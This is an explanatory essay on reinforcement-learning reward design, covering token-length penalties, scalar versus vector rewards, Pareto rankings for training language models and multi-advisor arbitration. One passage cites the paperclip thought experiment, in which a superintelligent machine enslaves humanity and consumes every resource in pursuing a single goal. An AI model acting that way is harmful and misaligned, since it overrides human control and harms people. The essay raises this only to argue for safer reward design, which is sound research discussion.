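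One remedy is to stop rewarding brevity once a response is short enough. *When Rewards Disagree* (2026), which trains models to reason about videos, applies no length penalty to responses of up to 1,596 tokens. Beyond that, the penalty rises steadily up to the maximum length of 4,096 tokens.

Discounting can also penalize length. Developers usually set the discount factor for language models to 1, but Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, use discounting to apply a small penalty to reasoning tokens. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token, a correct answer would be worth 0.90 after 1,000 tokens and 0.37 after 10,000. A wrong answer with a reward of 0 would be worth 0 at any length. In the example of the hard problem, 4,000 tokens would give an expected return of 0.30 × 0.67 = 0.20, four times as much as guessing.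 Discounting reduces the expected reward proportionally, so unlike a fixed penalty, it can't make the expected return of a long attempt negative. Ayoub and colleagues report that their method shortened the reasoning while preserving accuracy.

Other methods change the price from one problem to the next. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes methods that charge more on easy prompts and less on hard ones. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) gives a formula of this kind. Part of its charge is

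$$0.20 \times \frac{\text{length}}{512} \times \text{share of attempts that succeed} \times \mu$$

where μ depends on the style of reasoning the model picks and is 1.25 for the most thorough one. For a thorough response of 1,024 tokens, the charge is 0.5 if every attempt at the question succeeds but only about 0.06 if one in eight does. This makes sense when failures mean that the model needs to think more. If a question is beyond the model however long it thinks, the discount subsidises wasted effort.

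Users can set the price too. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with an adjustable effort level *b*. During training, the price of a token falls exponentially as the effort level rises:

$$k(b) = k_0\,e^{-(b-b_{\min})/\tau}$$

An exponential schedule makes the effort setting predictable for users. Suppose the benefit of one more token halves with every 1,000 tokens already written. Halving the per-token penalty then makes another 1,000 tokens worth writing. Because each equal step up in effort divides the penalty by the same factor, each step adds about the same length. DeepSeek's simplified analysis predicts this kind of linear relationship between effort and length, at least until the penalty reaches its upper limit.

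A penalty on total length has the same credit-assignment problem as a total reward, because it penalises useful and useless steps alike. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the penalty among steps according to how much each contributes to the answer. It measures contribution by the model's confidence in the correct answer, and credits a step only if it raises that confidence above its previous high. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead divides the penalty according to the role each part of the reasoning plays.

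Tokens are also a poor unit for comparing models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading commercial model, with small open models. Gemini could be more accurate for a given number of tokens, but the small models cost far less to run, so the ranking could change when the models were compared for a given amount of money.

### Deciding whether to think takes thought

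Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation. In the first example, the first second of search brought a net gain of 0.3 after deducting 0.5 for the time it took. If estimating that gain took 0.6 seconds, the deduction for those 0.6 seconds would be 0.3, which would cancel the gain. The agent could first work out whether the estimate was worth making, but that would take time too, and so on without end.

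In practice, agents have to stop this regress with a method that takes little computation. A brain could update Boureau and colleagues' average reward and controllability after each experience and use them across many tasks. Russell and Wefald designed their Othello program to use little computation in choosing its search steps. Token penalties move most of the computation into training. A trained language model doesn't have to compare α with the expected benefit of its next token, because training has already adjusted how likely it is to stop.

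Some evidence suggests that people face this cost too. In four experiments, Kukkonen, Braem and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Regulating Effort*, gave people cues about the reward or difficulty of either the next trial or the next six. Participants used the cues only when they applied to several trials. This would be expected if changing one's level of effort has a fixed cost that outweighs the benefit from a single trial.

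### Searches that pay only in combination

The easiest way to estimate the value of a computation is to assume it will be the last one before the agent acts. But two computations may be worth doing together even when neither is worth doing alone. Suppose option A gives a reward of 6, and option B gives 12 if two conditions both hold and nothing otherwise. Each condition has an even chance of holding, and checking one reduces the total reward by 0.5.

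Checking only the first condition has no benefit. If it fails, A is better, and if it holds, B is worth 6 on average, the same as A. Under the one-step rule, the agent therefore takes A immediately. If the agent instead checks the first condition and continues only when it holds, a quarter of the time it finds that B is worth 12. Its expected result is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.5. The checks reduce this by 0.75 on average, to 6.75, which is still more than the 6 from taking A immediately.

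Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general", although their program won with it. Hay and colleagues prove that the one-step rule may stop computing too soon but never continues when the best policy would stop. The rule is safest when each extra bit of thinking adds no more than the one before, which *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) assumes in its analysis of how long a model's responses should be.

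Reasoning often violates that assumption, since a long calculation may produce nothing useful until it is nearly finished. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) allows for this when it divides a token budget among several problems. In its model, a problem shows no progress until a certain number of tokens, after which progress rises quickly, slows to a peak and then falls if the reasoning continues. The best stopping point is where the gain from another token has fallen to the price λ. However, a problem should get no tokens unless its total gain exceeds the total price of its tokens, including the unproductive ones at the start. This corrects the one-step rule, but it requires predicting when progress will begin.

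### Caps instead of prices

An agent can also ration processing with a fixed limit. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2011) models a coordinator that divides a limited supply, such as glucose and oxygen, among three subsystems to maximize their total performance. Each subsystem's only objective is its own task, and its performance falls with the square of the gap between what it needs and what it gets.

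Suppose three subsystems need 13, 5 and 6, a total of 24, but the supply is only 12. If the coordinator has the true needs and the tasks matter equally, it should leave each subsystem short by the same amount, 4, so they receive 9, 1 and 2. Now suppose the coordinator can get the second subsystem's need only from that subsystem's own report. If the subsystem reports 11 instead of 5, total demand appears to be 30, each subsystem receives 6 less than its reported need, and the second one gets the full 5 it needs, so this rule rewards exaggeration.

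Alonso and colleagues show that when the coordinator knows the first subsystem's need but not the other two, its best rule is to cap what those two can receive. Each gets whatever it requests up to its cap, which depends only on the other's request. Neither can gain by misreporting its need, because it already receives any amount it requests up to the cap, and requesting more doesn't raise the cap. In the example, if each unknown need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12, the best rule guarantees each of them up to 2. With needs of 5 and 6, both receive 2 and the first subsystem receives 8. If the second subsystem needs only 0.5, it receives 0.5 and the third subsystem's cap rises to 3.

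Caps let subsystems with simple tasks perform them perfectly, whereas equal shortfalls would leave every subsystem short whenever the total supply was too small. Alonso and colleagues say this fits experiments in which people do two tasks at once. They also show that a brain could approach the best allocation simply by giving each subsystem some resources, and more only if it uses them up.

Alonso and colleagues assume that the coordinator can't compensate a subsystem for accepting less. They also consider only rules under which each subsystem does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and no reallocation could help one subsystem without harming another. Their result therefore doesn't show that caps are generally better than prices. If subsystems could pay for resources with money they would rather keep, exaggerating would cost them money, and a price might reveal their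 needs.

Language-model developers also use caps. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* cites one method that controls response length while the model is running and another that tightens a token limit during training. A cap on every response makes the longest delay predictable, but tokens saved on an easy problem can't go to a hard one. A penalty on each token can shift tokens to harder problems, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular response will be short.

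Rationing by caps removes payments between subsystems, but to set the caps, the coordinator still needs to measure performance on all the tasks on a common scale. In the example, it guarantees 2 to each of the two subsystems because at that point the expected shortfall of a subsystem that needs more is 5, the same as the first subsystem's shortfall. Another unit of supply would then be equally valuable to all three.

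## Several objectives and the cost of adding them up

A developer who subtracts a penalty for each token from the task reward has two objectives, correct answers and short ones, and has already decided how much correctness to trade for brevity. The model in training receives only the combined number. If it received the two numbers separately, the developer could postpone that decision or change it later. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they have different uses in mind for the single number.

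### Vectors, weights and the Pareto front

A vector reward has one number for each objective. Suppose the can-collecting robot looks after two floors of an office building. A can from the upper floor earns (1, 0) and a can from the lower floor earns (0, 1). If the robot collects seven cans upstairs and two downstairs, its return for that shift is (7, 2).

Scalarisation turns a vector into one number, usually by a weighted sum:

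$$f_w(G) = w_1G_1 + w_2G_2 + \dots + w_dG_d$$

With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the return (7, 2) becomes 4.5. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it becomes 6.

We can also compare some policies without choosing weights. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen et al., 2026) gives the usual definitions. One policy dominates another if its expected return is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy with expected returns of (7, 2) dominates one with (6, 2), but if the other policy has (2, 7), neither dominates. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, so any policy that does better on one objective does worse on another. The returns of all the Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front.

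### One reward for every ability

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) hypothesises that an agent could develop knowledge, perception and the other abilities that make up intelligence because they all help it to maximise reward. The reward can be simple if the world is complicated. In the paper's example, an agent receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to recognise pebbles, learn how tides move them, use vehicles, persuade people to help and eventually build a company. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2022) quotes this example at length.

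Silver and colleagues accept that an agent can have several objectives, but argue that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They also regard maximising a scalar as the general problem, and argue that a solution to it covers the special cases, whereas a method designed for one special case seldom works elsewhere. Richard Sutton, one of the four, was blunter in 2015, when he told Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley after a talk that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem", according to their paper *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*.

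Vamplew and colleagues think vector rewards are the general case. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors can handle scalars, whereas converting a vector to a scalar loses information. With equal weights, for example, (7, 2) and (2, 7) both become 4.5. They are right that information is lost, but a vector alone doesn't determine what the agent should do. If a designer adds a rule that scores every possible outcome, and the agent maximises the expected score, it is maximising a scalar again.

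"Scalar Reward Is Not Enough" accepts the hypothesis that maximizing reward is enough to produce some abilities, such as learning and imitation, but not all. It argues that human language probably requires several objectives, because a speaker may want to persuade someone now and still keep that person's trust. A scalar reward could also cover this case, since losing someone's trust can reduce later rewards.

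Their evidence from animals has a similar weakness. They conclude that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. They allow that a region at the front of the brain may represent something like a common currency, but point out that its exchange rates change with context, since food is worth more to a hungry animal. That is a good reason to reject fixed weights but not a scalar reward, because hunger can be part of the state on which the reward depends.

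Their case on safety is more persuasive. They liken the pebble collector to the well-known thought experiment of a superintelligent machine whose only aim is making paperclips, and which enslaves humanity and uses up every resource. They argue that even if a scalar reward were enough to produce general intelligence, it would not be enough to make that intelligence safe. People disagree about ethics and change their priorities, so a designer is unlikely to find the right trade-off at the first attempt. An agent that keeps its objectives separate could explain what it gave up to gain something else, and recognise when it doesn't know which trade-off people want. If a parrot got loose in an automated factory, such an agent could stop the line or ask someone, even if it had never had to weigh an animal's safety against production.

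Separate objectives alone don't make an agent safe. The designer still has to think of the right ones, and could then include them in a scalar reward as penalties. An agent whose reward vector has an entry for safety may still trade safety away if the rule for combining the entries allows it. Giving safety strict priority over everything else would prevent such trades, and a single real number generally can't express this. Apart from allowing such a priority, a vector helps mainly because people can see the trade-off and change it.

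Despite these advantages, learning with several objectives usually takes more computation, as Vamplew and colleagues acknowledge in their post. They also say that the algorithms are less mature, since multi-objective work made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research when they wrote.

### Two floors and one robot

Suppose the robot has three policies for a shift. It can stay upstairs and collect 10 cans, stay downstairs and collect 10, or split its time and collect only 4 on each floor because it has to wait for the lift. The returns are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If these are the only options, all three are Pareto-optimal.

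No weighted sum ranks the split shift first. If the upper floor has a weight of *w* and the lower floor a weight of 1 − *w*, staying on the upper floor scores 10*w*, staying on the lower floor scores 10(1 − *w*), and the split shift scores 4. At least one of the weights is 0.5 or more, so the robot can always score at least 5 by staying on the floor with the larger weight. Vamplew and colleagues describe the general problem that weighted sums never favour policies in concave parts of the Pareto front.

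Even when a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. If the split shift produced 6 cans on each floor, the robot would choose it for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.39 it would spend the whole shift downstairs, and at 0.61 upstairs. In their post, Vamplew and colleagues report that on some problems, tuning single-objective agents to find a safe policy took much longer than tuning multi-objective ones.

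The robot can collect more cans on average than the split shift's 4 per floor by tossing a coin before each shift and spending the whole shift on the floor it picks. Its average return is then (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both floors, so weighted sums correctly rule out the split shift if only averages matter. The split shift is better only if every shift has to be balanced, perhaps because people complain whenever the robot skips their floor for a day.

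If every shift has to be balanced, the designer can score each shift by the number of cans from whichever floor had fewer. Another rule averages each floor's cans over many shifts and takes the lower average. The two rules give the coin toss different scores.

| Policy | Average return | Weighted sum (0.5 each) | Average of the lower totals | Lower of the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs only | (10, 0) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
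| Downstairs only | (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Split shift | (4, 4) | 4 | **4** | 4 |
| Coin toss | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 | **5** |

The split shift ranks first when each shift is scored by its lower total. This score isn't a weighted sum, but it is still a scalar, and an agent that maximises its average is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. So the example shows a limit of adding objectives up, not of scalar reward.

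Taking the lower of the two averages means judging a policy by its worst objective, as in Skalse and Abate's example. Like Miura's thresholds and the limit on average emissions, this rule breaks the independence axiom, so no scalar utility produces the last column.

In their post, Vamplew and colleagues call the fourth column the expected scalarised return and the fifth the scalarised expected return. They point out that an agent can't maximise the scalarised expected return if it receives only a precalculated number. They think this favours vector rewards because the scalarised expected return is sometimes the better objective.

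One such case might be a building manager who looks only at monthly totals. But the manager could treat the whole month as one episode and score it by the lower of the two floors' totals. Over 20 shifts, the split shift collects 80 cans from each floor. Tossing a coin every day gives an average lower total of about 82, because the days seldom divide evenly between the floors. Alternating between the floors gives 100. Maximizing this scalar score therefore leads to a better plan than either the coin toss or the split shift, as long as the robot remembers which floor it cleaned last.

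The post also raises practical objections to scores that are not weighted sums. Someone has to keep a running total for each objective, and the agent needs those totals in its state because the best action may depend on them. If the score is known only at the end, the agent gets no reward until then, which slows learning. The designer can reduce the delay by using each change in the score as the reward when it happens. If the robot collects four cans upstairs and then four downstairs, the first four bring no reward, but each of the next four brings a reward of 1 because it raises the lower total. This does not remove the extra state, however. With up to 10 cans per floor, there are up to 121 combinations of totals for every situation the robot can be in.

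### What has to be a single number

The dispute over scalar reward involves three easily confused claims: that one number must determine the final choice, that one number must be the training signal, and that someone must fix the trade-off between objectives before training.

The robot can follow only one plan per shift, so it needs a way to choose between plans that don't dominate one another. A scalar score could make the choice, but so could a person looking at a list of plans and their expected returns. In their post, Vamplew and colleagues recommend that the agent learn a range of good policies and a person choose among them, without having to write down any weights. An agent that acts alone needs at least a ranking, and with uncertain outcomes it usually needs a cardinal scale.

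Štafa and colleagues tested whether the training signal must be one number. They trained simulated robots on seven movement tasks, six with two objectives and one with three. In most tasks, the robot had to move fast while using little energy. A single policy received the objectives' weights as an input, so the same network could learn to favour speed or economy. In one version, the critic, which estimates returns, learned to predict the weighted sum of the returns. In the other, it predicted the return for each objective separately, and the training program applied the weights afterwards.

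The two versions achieved almost identical hypervolumes over ten runs of each task. Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the policies match or beat, measured from a fixed reference point. For the robot with two floors and a reference point of (0, 0), it would be 4 × 4 = 16, all of it from the split shift.

The mathematics predicts this result, since the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. The experiment also shows that neural networks can learn the separate predictions about as well in practice. A value function can therefore learn from a vector. But in both versions, the policy learned to maximise a single weighted sum, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy can learn without one. In two tasks, the policies left gaps in part of the Pareto front, which Štafa and colleagues attribute to their use of weighted sums.

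Separate predictions for each floor would not be enough to score each shift by its lower total. The coin-toss policy collects 10 cans on one floor and none on the other, so each floor has an even chance of 0 or 10 cans. Each floor would have the same chances if the robot were equally likely to collect 10 cans on both floors or none on either. But the lower total averages 0 under the first policy and 5 under the second. An agent trained to produce balanced shifts has to learn how the objectives vary together, or learn the score directly.

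### Changing the trade-off after training

A self-driving car's reward might be a weighted sum of travel time, comfort, safety and fuel use. Vamplew and colleagues use this example to show why fixing the weights in advance can be a mistake. If the price of fuel rises sharply, a car trained on the old sum has to learn again with new weights. A car that had already learned policies for many sets of weights could immediately switch to a more economical policy.

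*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) tests a version of this that requires no extra experience. The agent acts only on its main objective, but it stores the components of each reward separately. About half of the training updates use the original weights. For the other half, the program multiplies each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4 and recalculates the reward for the stored step. The agent also receives a label for the version of the reward in use.

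On three simulated movement tasks, Nauman and colleagues then asked the trained agents to pursue different objectives, such as running at another speed, without further training. The agents averaged 0.58 on these objectives, compared with 0.26 for agents trained on one fixed reward. The 0.58 was close to the score of agents that had also practised the other objectives and had three times as much experience. Scores fell as the new objective differed more from the original, because the agent had less relevant experience to learn from.

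The extra rewards also raised performance on the original objective by about 10% across 23 tasks. In another experiment, the alternative rewards came from related tasks, and some helped while others did harm. The most helpful rewards tended to produce updates that more often opposed those for the main objective. The label lets the agent give a different answer for each reward. If it had to give the same answer for all of them, opposing updates would be a problem, and performance did drop sharply without the label. A small network also gained nothing from the method, presumably because it lacked the capacity for so many answers.

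These results are good evidence that the designer doesn't have to fix an exact trade-off before training. They don't show that training can do without scalars, because every update still used one. The designer also has to choose the components and the range of weights in advance.

### Predicting each component separately

Steven Byrnes proposed a smaller change in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* (2021). He assumes a future AI system would have a reward with many components, such as one for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's. A single value estimate can't show which component makes a plan attractive. It also adjusts slowly when the designer changes the reward. Byrnes compares this to a person who suddenly stops caring about being admired. They might go on watching football for months before noticing that they only watched it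 to fit in with friends.

He proposes that the agent keep a separate value estimate for each component and add the estimates up whenever it compares plans. Each component has its own temporal-difference error, and the sum of these errors trains the policy as before. At first, the agent behaves exactly as it would with a single estimate.

To see what happens when the designer changes the reward in the three-state example, suppose the reward of 10 for leaving C consists of 6 for a delivery and 4 for praise.

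| State | Delivery | Praise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| B | 5.4 | 3.6 | 9 |
| A | 4.86 | 3.24 | 8.1 |

If the designer stops counting praise, the agent can drop that column, and its values immediately become 6, 5.4 and 4.86. An agent that stored only the totals would have to correct them gradually through experience, starting with C.

Byrnes expects the extra value estimates to require only a few per cent more computation, whereas learning a separate policy for each component would multiply the computation several times. The single policy would therefore take longer to adapt. Someone who no longer cared about admiration might still think of a joke out of habit, but would find the idea unappealing. Byrnes argues that this is enough for safety, because a dangerous new plan would almost certainly have to pass through the value estimates first.

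The new values are correct only for the agent's current behaviour. If the two-floor robot has always worked upstairs, its estimates are 10 for the upper floor and 0 for the lower. Moving all the weight to the lower floor correctly reduces the value of its usual plan to 0, but the robot still has no estimate of how many cans it could collect downstairs. The method is therefore better for stopping an agent from pursuing something than for finding what it should do instead.

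Byrnes also suggests that an agent could act only if every component approved, by taking the lowest estimate instead of the sum. But these estimates are averages. The coin toss has estimates of 5 and 5, so it would pass any such test with a threshold below 5, even though every shift leaves one floor untouched.

One reply to the post points out that a similar method, successor features, already existed. It predicts measurable features of the agent's future, which the designer can then weight in any way. Nauman and colleagues compared a version of successor features with their own method on ten simulated movement tasks. The successor features version did substantially worse on both the main objective and the alternatives, though the training runs were short.

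### Training language models on several checks

Language models often have to satisfy several requirements at once. A program must pass a set of tests, and a medical answer should be accurate, complete and clear. Developers usually combine the results into one reward and train with a method such as GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt. An all-pass reward gives 1 only if the answer meets every requirement. A pass-rate reward gives the share of requirements the answer meets, so it rewards partial success but weights every requirement equally.

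Another approach adjusts each check's results for their average and spread before adding them up. Suppose a model writes four answers. The first passes only check 1, the second and third pass only check 2, and the fourth passes neither.

| Answer | Checks passed | Advantage from the sum | Advantage when each check is adjusted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check 1 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 2 and 3 | Check 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
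| 4 | Neither | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The adjusted version favours the first answer because fewer answers pass check 1. The adjustment prevents a check with a large spread from dominating the others, but it still sets an exchange rate between them. In this group, passing check 1 adds 2.31 to an answer's advantage and passing check 2 adds 2, and these figures will differ for the next prompt. The model's current success rates now determine the weights, instead of the developer.

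In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one group of criteria at a time instead of adding all the criteria together. They used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with expert-written rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. They sorted the criteria into five groups: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. While the model trained on a group, GRPO compared its answers on that group alone. The baseline trained on a weighted average of all the criteria, with the same number of updates. The table shows scores from 0 to 1 on 1,000 separate questions, averaged over five runs.

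| Model size (parameters) | All criteria together | One group at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| 4 billion | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| 8 billion | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| 14 billion | 0.762 | 0.788 |

Alternating did better at every model size, but it is hard to say how reliable the differences are. Lan and colleagues report standard errors of 0.08 to 0.18 points, but also one of 1.67 points for the largest model. If a point is a hundredth of the scale, that model gained 2.6 points, which could be due to chance if the larger error is correct.

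They argue that averaging makes good and mediocre answers harder to tell apart. When they scored 16 answers to each question, the combined reward had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate groups. Some reduction is inevitable, because an answer that does well on one group may do badly on another. But GRPO, as they use it, divides by the spread of the rewards, which would cancel a simple change of scale, so the lower variance can't fully explain the improvement.

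Alternating also uses a scalar reward at each stage, and the schedule determines how much influence each group has. The results changed with the order of the groups, so Lan and colleagues added a search for a good order. The method therefore replaces a choice of weights with a choice of schedule. If the gains are real, though, they show that the best reward to train on at a given moment can differ from the score the developer ultimately cares about.

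### Rankings that leave conflicts open

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* and train a model without giving each answer a reward. In their example, three programs take three tests. Program 1 passes the first two tests, program 2 passes only the third, and program 3 passes only the first. Program 1 dominates program 3 because it passes the one test that program 3 passes and another as well. Program 2 passes the third test, which the others fail, but fails the first, which they both pass, so it doesn't dominate either of them and neither dominates it.

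An all-pass reward would treat all three programs as equal failures. A pass-rate reward would put program 1 above program 2, although no one has decided that the first two tests together matter more than the third. Yamashita and colleagues train the model only on the fact that program 1 is better than program 3. Each program has a score $s_i$, which rises as the model becomes more likely to write that program than a fixed reference model is. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for every complete ranking. Three of the six possible rankings put program 1 above program 3, and their probabilities add up to:

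$$P(1 \text{ above } 3) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_3}}$$

Training increases this probability, which is 0.5 if the two scores are equal and about 0.73 if $s_1$ is higher by 1. Program 2's score no longer appears in the formula, so the comparison doesn't push it up or down. The method still uses scalar scores and minimises a single loss, but no one has to decide how program 2 compares with the others.

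In a small experiment, a policy filled in the blanks in a program that had to print one word for multiples of 3, another for multiples of 11 and a third for multiples of both. Each number from 1 to 60 was a separate check. With Pareto rankings, the policy in all five runs reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after roughly 100,000 attempts. With the all-pass reward, it never reached that level in 512,000 attempts, and with the pass-rate reward, it reached it in only one of five runs.

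The only number up to 60 that is a multiple of both 3 and 11 is 33, so a program that ignores the combined case can still pass 59 of the 60 checks. After 153,600 attempts, the policies trained on pass rate passed 98% of the checks on average, but that average hid their 0.03% chance of getting 33 right. Those trained on Pareto rankings had a 99.28% chance.

With real language models, the gains were smaller. The table shows the percentage of problems on which the model met every requirement, and includes GDPO, which adjusts each check separately before combining them. The first three tests involve writing programs, and the last two involve following several instructions at once.

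| Test | All-pass reward | Pass-rate reward | GDPO | Pareto rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.5 | 42.5 | 36.5 | 44.7 |
| MBPP, 4 billion parameters | 66.5 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| APPS Introductory | 23.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 | 25.9 |
| IFM5 | 56.4 | 57.1 | 56.8 | 61.3 |
| MulDimIF | 88.3 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 90.1 |

Pareto rankings came first on every test, but their lead was sometimes small compared with the variation between runs, and the APPS result comes from a single run. GDPO had no consistent advantage over plain pass rates in these tests, but Yamashita and colleagues ran it only as a baseline for their own method.

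Other results help separate the effect of the rankings from that of the training formula. On MBPP with the smaller model, the new formula scored 42.0 with programs ranked by pass rate, and a GRPO update using the Pareto comparisons scored 40.5. The improvement therefore seems to depend on both. On IFM5, however, a simpler method that trained on each Pareto comparison separately scored 61.0, almost as much as the full method.

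A method that meets every requirement more often can still do worse on one of them. On mathematics problems with extra instructions, and with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, Pareto rankings gave the highest share of answers that were correct and followed every instruction, at 21.4% compared with 20.2% for the all-pass reward. But they gave fewer correct answers overall, at 26.9% compared with 31.4%.

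The method also learns nothing from a group of answers in which none dominates another, as Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge. The robot's three shifts, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), form such a group. This is a smaller problem for programs, because a correct program passes every test and dominates all the programs that fail one. None of the robot's shifts is best for both floors, so someone still has to decide whether the floors need equal attention every day.

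## Subsystems that each have their own values

An agent can predict several objectives separately and still have one policy that learns from their sum. A more radical design gives each objective its own learner, with separate rewards, value estimates and best action. The agent can take only one action at a time, so it needs an arbitrator, a rule that turns the learners' values into a single action. This rule determines whether the subsystems need a common scale.

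### Highest value, largest sum or most votes

Suppose an animal can go to an orchard, a stream or a meadow. One subsystem has learned what each place is worth for food, another for water and a third for safety.

| | Orchard | Stream | Meadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Water | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Sum | 12 | 13 | 16 |

If the arbitrator picks the option with the highest single value, the animal goes to the orchard. If the arbitrator adds up the values for each option and picks the highest total, the animal goes to the meadow. If each subsystem votes for its best option, the animal goes to the stream, by two votes to one.

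Letting the highest value win uses only one number in the table. If a predator moved into the orchard and the safety value there fell to −100, the food subsystem's 10 would still be the highest number, and the animal would still go to the orchard. Voting doesn't use the amounts, so the meadow, which is second best for all three subsystems, gets no votes. Adding uses every number in the table, but only makes sense if the numbers are in the same unit.

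Multiplying all the water subsystem's rewards by 10 changes its values to 0, 80 and 60. The animal would act as before if this subsystem alone controlled it. But the highest value is now 80, and the sums are 12, 85 and 70, so both of these rules now send the animal to the stream, while the vote gives the same result as before.

Since the water subsystem would act the same way on either scale, it can't learn from its own experience which one is right. The common unit has to come from elsewhere, such as from a designer who decides how much water a unit of food is worth. The arbitrator could cancel the factor of 10 by rescaling every subsystem's values to run from 0 to 1, but then a slight preference for one drink over another would count as much as a desperate need for food. Voting needs no common unit, but it is subject to Arrow's theorem, and if there are only two subsystems, they tie whenever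 they disagree.

### Adding up separate predictions

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed the additive rule into a method of learning. Each subsystem $j$ has its own reward function and learns $Q_j(s,a)$, the return it expects from each action. The arbitrator picks the action with the highest total:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_j Q_j(s,a)$$

They argue that this has advantages over designs in which the subsystems only recommend actions. The meadow illustrates one advantage, since no subsystem would recommend it.

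The agent's overall reward is the sum of the subsystems' rewards, so whoever defines those rewards also decides how much each one counts relative to the others. Splitting the reward this way gives the agent several simpler learning problems, because a subsystem that predicts only food may be able to ignore much of the world. The sum of the subsystems' predictions is the right prediction for the whole agent if they are all based on the same future behaviour. Whether they are depends on how each subsystem learns.

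In Q-learning, the most common method, a subsystem moves its estimate towards

$$r_j + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the next action. The maximum means that each subsystem predicts its return as if it would choose every later action itself. In another method, called Sarsa, it moves the estimate towards

$$r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a'), \quad \text{where } a' \text{ is the action the agent takes next}$$

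According to Russell and Zimdars, the agent reaches the best overall policy if its subsystems use Sarsa, but local Q-learning leads to worse behaviour.

### An agent that waits forever

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly this can turn out. Suppose an agent can eat, drink or wait. Eating gives the food subsystem 10, drinking gives the water subsystem 10, and either action ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9. Each subsystem calculates the value of waiting as if the agent's next action will be the one that gives that subsystem 10, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to each.

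| | Eat | Drink | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food subsystem | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Water subsystem | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 18 |

The agent waits, and because the values in the table are the same at the next step, it waits again and never eats or drinks. Each subsystem's estimate would be correct if that subsystem controlled the agent, but the total of 18 would be correct only if the agent both ate and drank at the next step.

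The agent resembles Buridan's ass, which stands between food and water and dies because it can't decide. Laroche and colleagues point out that the cause is different. The donkey is stuck because its options are equally good, and a coin toss would save it, whereas the agent waits because waiting scores clearly higher than the other options in the table. If water were worth only 2, waiting would still score 9 + 1.8 = 10.8, more than the 10 from eating. In general, for rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the agent waits whenever $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$ is greater than both $r_1$ and $r_2$. With ten subsystems that each expect 10 from a different option, waiting wins at any discount factor above 0.1.

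The same error can occur when the agent could satisfy all its subsystems in turn. In another example, an agent stands against a wall with three fruits around it, each two steps away and worth 1 to a different subsystem. A step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. At a discount factor of 0.9, such a step scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.73 = 2.36. Walking into the wall leaves the agent where it is and scores 3 × 0.81 = 2.43, so the agent walks into the wall indefinitely.

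A low discount factor can prevent this. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent can't get stuck in this way if its rewards are never negative, its actions have no random effects, it can undo every move, and the discount factor is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions to move in, that limit is one third. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away is then worth about 0.00002, so distant goals barely affect the agent's choices. The agent also can't get stuck if no action is worse for any subsystem than losing a turn. This condition can hold when a machine schedules jobs that only move forward, but not when an agent moves around a map.

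### Learning from the choices the agent makes

To fix this, each subsystem can predict its return under the arbitrator's choices, as in Sarsa. Suppose the agent starts with the estimates in the table and keeps waiting, and each update fully replaces the old estimate. The food subsystem updates its value for waiting using the value of the agent's next action, which is to wait again, so the value falls from 9 to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The water subsystem's value falls in the same way, and the total drops from 18 to 16.2. After six updates, the total is 9.57. Eating and drinking still score 10, so the agent stops waiting.

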